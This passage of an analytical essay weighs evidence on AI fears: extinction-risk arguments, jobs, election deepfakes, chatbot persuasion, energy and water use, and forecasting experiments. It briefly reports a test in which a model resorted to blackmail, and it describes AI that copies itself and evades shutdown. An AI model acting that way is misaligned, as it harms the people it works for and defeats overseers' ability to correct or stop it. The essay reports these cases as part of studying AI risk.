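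Hinton and Mitchell disagree on the same point in Quanta Magazine. Hinton argues that any sufficiently intelligent agent will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. Mitchell replies that someone fetching a cup of coffee doesn't start by accumulating the world's resources. Defenders of Hinton's view can answer that other values restrain people, and that the open question is whether developers can give AI the same restraint. The blackmail test shows that a model may choose a harmful means nobody requested. Anthropic's success in training the behaviour away suggests that restraint can be taught, at least for situations that developers think to test.

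People can also reach very different totals from the table without disagreeing sharply about any one step. Someone who cut each of Carlsmith's six probabilities by a third would get about 0.45%, less than a tenth of his total. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought Carlsmith's estimate was far too low, partly because people who divide a prediction into many steps are tempted to give each one a moderate probability, which makes the product small.

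In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad questions whether AI could rapidly improve itself until it was far more intelligent than people. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. For example, maintaining the historical growth in transistor density on computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He adds that progress tends to stall on whichever part of the process is slowest to improve, and that a claim this dramatic needs strong evidence.

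The usual reply is that AI would also supply more researchers. Suppose that each time total research effort doubles, the quality of AI software doubles r times. Progress slows if r is below 1, but if r is above 1, better software adds to the research effort fast enough for each doubling to come sooner than the last. Forethought's researchers think r may well be above 1, but their range of estimates includes values below it, and Erdil's point about scarce computing power applies either way. Thorstad's observation about chips is therefore relevant but not decisive. Some of the dangers, such as an engineered pandemic or a gradual loss of human control, also would not require an intelligence explosion.

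If Thorstad is right about the arguments, people who confidently put the risk at 10% or 25% are claiming more than they can support. He still needs a further argument to show that the true risk is much lower, because a weak case for 10% does not by itself support 0.01%. He argues that the burden of proof lies with those who predict something unprecedented. His opponents reply that building machines more capable than people would itself be unprecedented, so humanity's past survival is a poor guide to the future.

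## Evidence on jobs, elections, electricity and water

Claims about jobs, elections and water supplies are easier to check than claims about extinction, because people already collect figures on all three. A claim can be wrong because the effect is real but much smaller than people say, because it comes later than predicted, or because AI causes harm in a different way than people expected.

### What people fear about jobs

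A September 2026 poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found Americans optimistic about AI's contribution to science but concerned that it may take jobs. They wanted to slow its development, not stop it. In May, CBS News (2026) had asked 2,064 adults how AI would affect the number of jobs in the US, and 65% expected a decrease, 18% an increase and 17% no effect. According to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago*, 71% of adults in June 2026 expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

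Far fewer people fear for their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers told Gallup they worried that technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. The two results are compatible, because if AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs but nine in ten workers would keep theirs.

Fewer still say they have already lost a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned from YouGov in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, about 6% had found a job that did not exist before AI, and about 9% had won a promotion they thought was related to AI. Three percent of the American workforce is roughly five million people, but the estimate rests on fewer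 than 40 respondents.

Workers also may not know why they lost a job, even after their employer explains it. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports that Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 positions on one day in April 2026, and that both cited their investment in AI. If a company dismisses people to pay for data centres, that does not show that AI can do their work.

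### The radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and said hospitals should therefore stop training them. This is probably the best-known failed forecast about AI and jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* quotes him calling the prediction "completely obvious", though he added that it might take ten years. The economist Joshua Gans, who attended the Toronto conference where Hinton spoke, recalls that nobody on stage objected, including Yoshua Bengio, who was sitting beside Hinton.

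Ten years later, the US has about 10% more radiologists and still has a shortage. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts their average pay at $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, so any student who took Hinton's advice in 2016 gave up a very well-paid career. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, increased the radiology staff at its main site by 55%, to 400.

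The technology did advance, and American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, some of which spot possible tumours or draft parts of a report. But besides interpreting scans, radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. The public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Patients may also insist on a human reader. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans who should read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than people, 81% preferred AI and a human together, 14% a human alone and 3% AI alone.

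Demand for scans also grew, with caseloads rising 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI had made imaging cheaper and faster. If AI cut the time a radiologist spends on each scan by 12%, 25% more scans would still mean 10% more work (1.25 × 0.88 = 1.10). An employer needs fewer people only when the time AI saves outweighs the growth in demand.

According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton said in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His correction is fair about image analysis, but it understates the error in his advice to stop training radiologists, which wrongly assumed that a job disappears when a machine learns its main task.

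### What employment figures show in 2026

Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The loss may reflect a shortage of workers rather than AI. The workforce shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year, and one economist Rainey quotes thinks employers cannot find enough people. Investment in AI helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs. The 4.0% unemployment rate is only partly reassuring, because it excludes people who have given up looking for work.

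The strongest evidence that AI is already affecting employment concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the US, to compare occupations that AI affects less with those whose tasks it can do. In November 2025 they reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones. In the August 2026 revision, which covers millions of workers through June 2026, the gap is 19%. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

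The 19% is the gap between these young people's employment and what it would have been if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed occupations. It does not mean that a fifth of them lost their jobs. If both groups started with 100 jobs and the less exposed group grew to 110, a 19% gap would leave the exposed group with 89, a fall of 11. Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. Dixon's survey question would not capture this, because people who were never hired for a job cannot report losing it.

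France shows a similar pattern. Since late 2022, according to Banque de France's *Generative AI*, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. The number of contracts ending has also fallen, and firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from other firms in total employment.

Researchers still dispute whether AI caused the American gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. The gap persists when they leave out technology firms or account for rising interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

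Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign of the damage in one of those surveys. They examined unemployment among recent graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. New graduates look for work in those months, and in earlier years their unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year. The 2026 rate did not spike compared with previous summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added almost two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

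Both studies could be right. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer and now works in a shop is missing from the exposed occupations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues track, but Fairlie and Wu count that graduate as employed. Neither study can show whether this happens often enough to reconcile the results.

The claim that AI is already wiping out jobs therefore overstates the losses so far. It may also misidentify how the harm occurs, since the most likely early harm is to people who never get a first job in their field. It is too early to judge the forecast of the 71% who expect fewer jobs within 20 years, or Dario Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. To reach the low end of that range, unemployment would have to climb to two and a half times its 2025 level by 2030. Sam Altman has already said he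 was wrong about timing, because he expected AI to have displaced more people by now.

### The fakes that were supposed to decide elections

Many people expected AI-made disinformation to do serious damage in 2024, when more than half the world's population lived in countries holding national elections. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, based on a survey of about 1,500 experts, ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Eric Schmidt predicted in 2023 that the 2024 elections would be "a mess" because social media companies were not protecting people from AI fakes. In an AP-NORC poll in autumn 2023, 58% of US adults expected AI to increase the spread of false information during the 2024 presidential election.

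Some of the expected election fakes did appear. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. But researchers found little such material overall. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, identified 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or faked media in the 2024 British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no evidence that AI had measurably changed the result of the American presidential election. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections that year.

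These studies cannot prove that AI had no effect. Researchers see public posts much more easily than private messages, and Meta had an interest in reporting a low number. None of these methods would detect an effect of a few hundred votes. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with predictions of a flood.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, suggest why deceptive deepfakes did not flood elections. They examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some campaigns, for example, had used AI to translate speeches. Where people did intend to deceive, they could usually have made something similar cheaply without AI, by editing a video or miscaptioning an old photograph. Most people who share political falsehoods already want to believe them, so making a fake more realistic has little effect.

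The 58% in the AP-NORC poll were probably literally right, because AI did add some false material. People who expected fakes to swing the elections overestimated their effect. They also assumed that a shortage of convincing fakes had been protecting voters, which is doubtful.

### Chatbots that argue, and chatbots that get the date wrong

Experiments published in 2025 point to a different danger, that chatbots can change people's political views through conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by as much as 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference, though many warnings about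 AI propaganda had focused on it. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbot persuasion during real election campaigns. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point preference scale, about four times the effect of typical video advertisements in earlier elections. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shift among opposition voters was about 10 points.

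None of these numbers is a share of votes. Participants had also agreed to the conversation, while a campaign would have to find voters willing to argue with its chatbot. A rough estimate of the effect on the electorate is

average shift = share of voters who have such a conversation × shift per conversation

If 5% of likely Trump voters had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, the average shift among all likely Trump voters would have been 0.2 points, too small to decide most elections. The shift could be much larger if a company quietly gave a political slant to a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people already use.

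A more ordinary danger in the 2026 midterm elections was that chatbots would misinform voters. According to Labow, 21% of American adults had used AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, or planned to. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (NPR, November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the public website.

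If 14% of answers were wrong and the errors were independent, a voter who asked three questions would have about a 36% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Nobody has counted how many people missed a deadline or went to the wrong polling place as a result. These errors can occur without a propagandist, and a detector of faked videos would not catch them. Voters who distrust sensational clips may still trust a calm paragraph about registration deadlines.

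### One query and one household

A popular claim is that each question to a chatbot uses a bottle of water. The measurements Google published for its Gemini chatbot in August 2025 can be compared directly with an American home's daily use of about 29 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 300 gallons (1,100 litres) of water.

| | Electricity | Water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One median text prompt | 0.24 watt-hours | 0.26 millilitres |
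| Fifty such prompts | 12 watt-hours | 13 millilitres |
| An average US household in a day | 29,000 watt-hours | 1,100,000 millilitres |
| Fifty prompts as a share of the household's day | 0.04% | 0.001% |

On these figures, it takes about 1,900 prompts to use a half-litre bottle of water. Fifty prompts use less than a tablespoon.

The claim that AI uses a bottle of water per question has two sources. In 2023, Li, Ren and colleagues estimated in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* that GPT-3 used half a litre for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length answers. People who repeat this as a bottle per question exaggerate it at least tenfold. In 2024, the *Washington Post* and researchers at the University of California, Riverside estimated that GPT-4 used 519 millilitres, about a bottle, to write one 100-word email. They assumed that the email took 140 watt-hours of electricity, almost 600 times Google's figure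 for a median prompt.

Google's water figure leaves out the water that power stations use to generate the electricity. A 2024 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory implies an average of about 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour for American data centres. Including this water raises the total to roughly 1.3 millilitres per prompt, so the bottle would last for about 370 prompts instead of 1,900. The popular claim is still too high by a factor of hundreds.

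The table covers only typical text prompts, not the training of models. Generating a video or running an agent for hours uses far more electricity than answering a question. If an agent did as much computing as a thousand median prompts, it would use 240 watt-hours, or about 0.8% of the household's daily electricity. For someone who runs several agents all day, electricity use would no longer be negligible.

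### From one query to every data centre

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (*AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, Enlit World, April 2026). That is roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity, or as much as about 46 million American households use. The International Energy Agency expects the total to reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 (*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, Asianet Newsable, November 2026). Use would grow by nearly 16% a year, and AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase.

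Typical text prompts account for very little of the electricity data centres use. Ten billion median text prompts a day would use about 0.9 terawatt-hours a year, less than 0.2% of data centres' 2025 consumption. The rest goes to training, heavier uses of AI, and the streaming, storage and business software that data centres ran long before ChatGPT. A person who stops asking a chatbot questions therefore saves almost no electricity, and a company that advertises how little energy a prompt uses reveals very little about its total consumption.

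The claim that AI is draining the country's water also looks exaggerated when compared with national totals. The Lawrence Berkeley report estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in all of 2023, while US public water systems supply about 39 billion gallons every day.

### Why the neighbours can still be right

However, a data centre draws its water and power from a particular place. A facility that runs constantly at 100 megawatts uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, as much as about 83,000 homes, and some new AI sites are planned for ten times that. *The Oregonian* reported in 2022 that Google's data centres in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, had used 355 million gallons the previous year, more than a quarter of the city's water. A resident's worry about the water supply there had a factual basis, unlike the belief that a single question to an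 AI uses a bottle of water.

A data center's water use depends largely on its cooling system. Evaporating water removes heat with relatively little electricity. Systems that circulate the same liquid in a closed loop lose very little water but often need more electricity. A site that is harmless in a wet region may strain supplies in a dry one, especially in summer, when cooling needs peak and rivers run low.

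Higher electricity bills are a reasonable worry too. When large new customers arrive faster than power companies can add supply, the price of guaranteed supply rises for everyone on the grid. The independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost of securing power supplies for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centres. How much of these costs households pay depends on local rules about who pays for new power stations and lines.

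Opposition to AI data centres is widespread. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete* describes a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 65% of Americans said they would oppose one in their community. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) cites a CNBC count in which voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures on November 3. Some of those voters may believe the story about the bottle, but they would have voted the same way without it.

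Local opponents can still overestimate what is coming. The International Energy Agency says that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and that developers will not build all of them. Adding up every announcement therefore exaggerates future demand, and delays in connecting sites to the grid will postpone some of that demand. A town considering one proposal can ask for firmer numbers, such as the megawatts in the grid application and the gallons in the water permit.

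## Experiments on why people misjudge AI and what changes their minds

People who think others are wrong about AI usually say that the public can't grasp exponential growth, that sceptics are in denial, that campaigners are too influenced by films, or that companies have a commercial interest. Researchers have tested a few such explanations in experiments. They have also tried to change people's minds about AI, mostly with little success.

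### Doubling and adding

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by a steady percentage, often by projecting it along a nearly straight line. Since the 1970s, researchers have found it in forecasts of pollution and retirement savings, whether the figures appear in tables, graphs or word problems.

Suppose AI can complete tasks that take people one hour. One forecaster expects this time horizon to double every four months, and another expects it to grow by an hour every four months.

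| Months from now | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling (hours) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Adding an hour (hours) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The two forecasts are identical for the first four months, and after two years one is nine times the other.

Meikle (2018), in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, measured the bias by asking 455 Americans to guess, without a calculator, how much a bank account starting with $1 would hold after 20 and 40 years. Each participant saw one of six growth rates, four of which appear here.

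| Yearly growth | Correct balance after 40 years | Guessed too low for year 20 | Guessed too low for year 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $45 | 61% | 79% |
| 25% | $7,523 | 79% | 88% |
| 50% | $11 million | 98% | 100% |
| 100% | $1.1 trillion | 92% | 95% |

At 50% growth, the median guess for year 40 works out at about $135. Adding 50 cents a year would have given $21, so participants allowed for some compounding but not nearly enough.

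The University of Kansas article *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* quotes Meikle on a similar puzzle, the value of a penny after 64 doublings. The article gives the value as more than $184 billion, but the correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

### Whether the bias distorts AI forecasts

Meikle told his participants how fast the money grew. People who forecast AI have to estimate the growth rate themselves and decide whether it will last, so a low forecast may come from expecting a slowdown rather than from bad arithmetic.

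In September 2017, Meikle also asked 213 people about AI directly. They estimated when computers would manage various tasks, including four that he counted as already done. The median answers for those four ranged from 2020 to 2030. For example, participants expected AI to beat a professional poker player in 2020, though it had done so earlier in 2017. They clearly underestimated the AI of the time, but many may have missed the news.

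In his test of forecasts, the public expected advanced AI sooner than experts did, which contradicted his prediction that people would expect it later because they underestimate exponential growth. The median member of the public gave a 50% chance of AI that could do most human professions by 2040, compared with 2045 for experts in an earlier survey. For a computer passing an hour-long Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in written conversation, the dates were 2030 for the public and 2040 for experts.

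No published experiment appears to have shown people past values of an AI measure such as the time horizon, asked them to predict future ones, and tested whether poor arithmetic explained the low forecasts. Many writers nevertheless treat the question as settled. The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* blames a human bias towards assuming that linear trends will continue. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes the weaker claim that AI "may be" another case of people misunderstanding exponential growth.

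The LEAP public's forecast that AI would not reach eight-hour tasks until 2037 looks like exponential growth bias, and Benjamin Todd blamed some of his own low forecasts on thinking in percentage points. But a forecaster can understand doubling and still expect it to stop. *Position*, a 2026 paper that disputes exponential growth in AI capabilities, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concluded that the fastest growth was already over. METR's measurement in May 2026 counts against that, because it doubled the record at 80% success, and an S-curve rises more and more slowly after its midpoint. The paper's forecast may therefore be wrong, but not because of exponential growth bias.

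Meikle's other explanation is motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach conclusions one wants to be true. For a later paper, he and Bryan Bonner ran two experiments with several hundred Americans. According to the University of Kansas, participants rejected the unpleasant implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. This gives the idea some experimental support, but it doesn't show that those participants were wrong, because a person can expect AI to improve quickly and have good reasons to doubt that the result will be bad.

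### Judging AI as if it were a person

*Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024), a study by researchers at Harvard, offers the best experimental explanation for one common error. It found that people judge AI's ability the way they judge a person's. If a person can't do an easy sum, we reasonably assume that they can't do calculus either. When participants saw AI fail an easy task, they likewise took it as strong evidence of low ability overall.

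Inferring general ability from performance on one task works badly for AI, because the tasks that are hard for AI differ from those that are hard for people. In autumn 2026, the leading models were producing new mathematical proofs while failing to make a readable chart. A person would underestimate these models after seeing only the chart, and might trust them with work they can't do after seeing only the proofs. This could explain why people draw such broad conclusions from a single viral mistake, and why others expect a model with a high test score to do well at a job.

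People also project their own preferences onto AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants made choices and then predicted what generative AI would choose, and their predictions leaned towards their own answers. A generous person may therefore expect a chatbot to be generous without any evidence about it. People make the same mistake about one another, and in September 2025 the researchers recruited another 300 participants to compare the size of the two effects.

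### Four months of argument in the XPT

The XPT, whose AI forecasts mostly proved too low, also tested whether experts and superforecasters could persuade each other. Participants discussed the risks for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. At the end, the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

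They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Their evidence is that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long term but not about the short term. This pattern is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it, because a person who honestly expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable would make similar forecasts.

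The same participants expected other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk to be higher than they were, and so were wrong about how many people shared their view. This error can be checked without knowing the true risk, because the tournament recorded those forecasts.

### Twenty-two people, eight weeks

Some readers of the XPT results thought that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk, while others thought that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. To test both complaints, the Forecasting Research Institute spent April and May 2023 running an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the result.

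The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI risk. It found the concerned group largely through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the wider effective altruism community. Participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

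| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Argument explains little of even the small convergence in the medians. The sceptics' mean fell while their median rose, so as a group they did not clearly move towards the other side. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. They had learned this from the news that spring and might have done so without the project.

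In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics and the concerned group summarised each other's arguments well, which is moderate evidence that neither side had simply misunderstood the other. But a reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out at least one of the concerned group's main points, that survival requires many things to go right.

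The two groups also disagreed less than it appears from the headline numbers. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe damage to humanity within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. They differed mostly on speed. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected it by 2450.

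The project can't show how stubborn people are in general, because its 22 participants were chosen for their strong disagreement. It is also normal for adversarial collaborations not to convert opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

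Readers disagreed about what to conclude from the sceptics not changing their minds. One argued that if a long argument fails to persuade careful people with good forecasting records, the argument is probably weak. Another thought the concerned side needs longer arguments because it predicts something unlike the past, while sceptics can cite past experience.

### The questions that divided them

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates of the risk. They gave the probability of each event, and of an existential catastrophe if it happened. The researchers worked out the remaining figure from the rule that today's estimate must equal the average of the possible later ones:

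P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe if no)

The rule limits how much a sceptic can expect to change their mind. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently believe they have more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise their estimate to 1%, because that possibility alone would push today's estimate above 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk estimate if yes / if no |
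| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
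| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

These are group medians, so the figures in a row need not fit the formula exactly.

The question about dangerous abilities was among the best for bringing the sides together, but its answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Faster economic growth, a common topic in arguments about AI, would not have changed the median member's estimate of the risk in either group. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make both groups' forecasts on the last question look low, but by their own answers a "yes" should barely change their views. Impressive new models are therefore unlikely to settle the argument over existential risk.

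Each group's most informative question was whether its own peers would change their minds. This may reflect conformity, or a sensible assumption that trusted colleagues would change their minds only if they had seen important new evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation more likely, but they couldn't separate the two in this project.

### Telling people when AI will arrive

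The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about losing jobs to technology when they are told AI will threaten jobs sooner. In March 2024, they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no forecast. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that, on average, reading a forecast increased concern about unemployment from technology. Closer dates generally did not increase it further, and no forecast changed support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

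Participants barely changed their own predictions of when AI would take jobs. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss. People may have found that forecast more believable, but this is a guess, and one of three similar groups can reach statistical significance by chance.

Menon and Zhang describe Americans' beliefs about automation as stubborn, but some people were right not to change their minds. The researchers gave participants a description of AI that could replace workers from software engineers to nurses, and those who doubted that this would happen by 2026 were correct. An experiment on correcting errors would need to give people facts, such as how chatbots produce answers or what AI can already do, and then check whether their beliefs became more accurate.

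No experiment appears to have shown people a current model at work and measured how their timelines changed. Using AI is not enough to correct people's misjudgments of it, since the programmers in METR's 2025 trial still wrongly believed afterward that AI had saved them time. Seeing a result that contradicts their predictions may do more to change people's minds. In one biosecurity study, many forecasters lowered their estimates of outbreak risk after learning how little AI had helped beginners in the laboratory, which contradicted what they had predicted, though the study had no comparison group.

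Campaigners are more interested in what raises concern, and a message can do that without making anyone's beliefs more accurate. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work in campaign communications, tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead of extinction. They list exponential growth bias among the reasons warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people, but testing which message works better can't show that this bias is the cause.

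### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of the AI safety movement often say that stories about extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the US and Britain. They showed participants different portrayals of AI's risks and then measured their concerns.

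Participants remained concerned about present harms after reading apocalyptic warnings, and they consistently worried more about those harms than about catastrophe. Sympathy with the safety movement among the researchers is unlikely to explain the result, since Hoes contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom" when announcing it.

The experiments refute the claim that hearing about extinction makes ordinary readers care less about bias or lost jobs, at least in the short run. But critics often mean that existential risk takes up politicians' time, newspaper space and funders' money. An online experiment can't test that, because a reader can worry about two things at once, while a committee with limited time has to choose between them. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore goes too far in treating the distraction claim as simply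 false. Its title also suggests that one worry increases the other, which is a stronger claim than that neither reduces the other.

### Explanations without experiments

Some of the most popular explanations lack comparable evidence. Many people blame science fiction for fears of AI, but nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to watch science fiction films and then measured their forecasts. Media hype is a little better studied. Hoes and Gilardi varied what people read, but they measured concern rather than the accuracy of people's beliefs.

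Financial interest plausibly biases people on both sides. *Why smart people make weak arguments* suggests that company leaders have come to believe their own hype, and that writers and academics whose livelihoods AI threatens have lowered their standards for arguments against it. Because financial interest could explain both overestimates and underestimates of AI, almost any opinion can seem to support this explanation. A real test would compare the accuracy of forecasters who are equally knowledgeable about AI but have different financial stakes in it. Todd's finding that company leaders were slightly too optimistic doesn't show that financial interest biased them, because optimists are also more likely to join AI companies.

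People usually attribute short timelines in EA to community pressure, but selection and deference could produce agreement without anyone feeling pressed to conform. An organiser could easily test for deference at the next summit by showing half the guests the previous median before they answer and the other half afterwards. If the first group's answers clustered more tightly around that median, the difference would measure how much guests defer to one another, but it wouldn't show whether the median is right.
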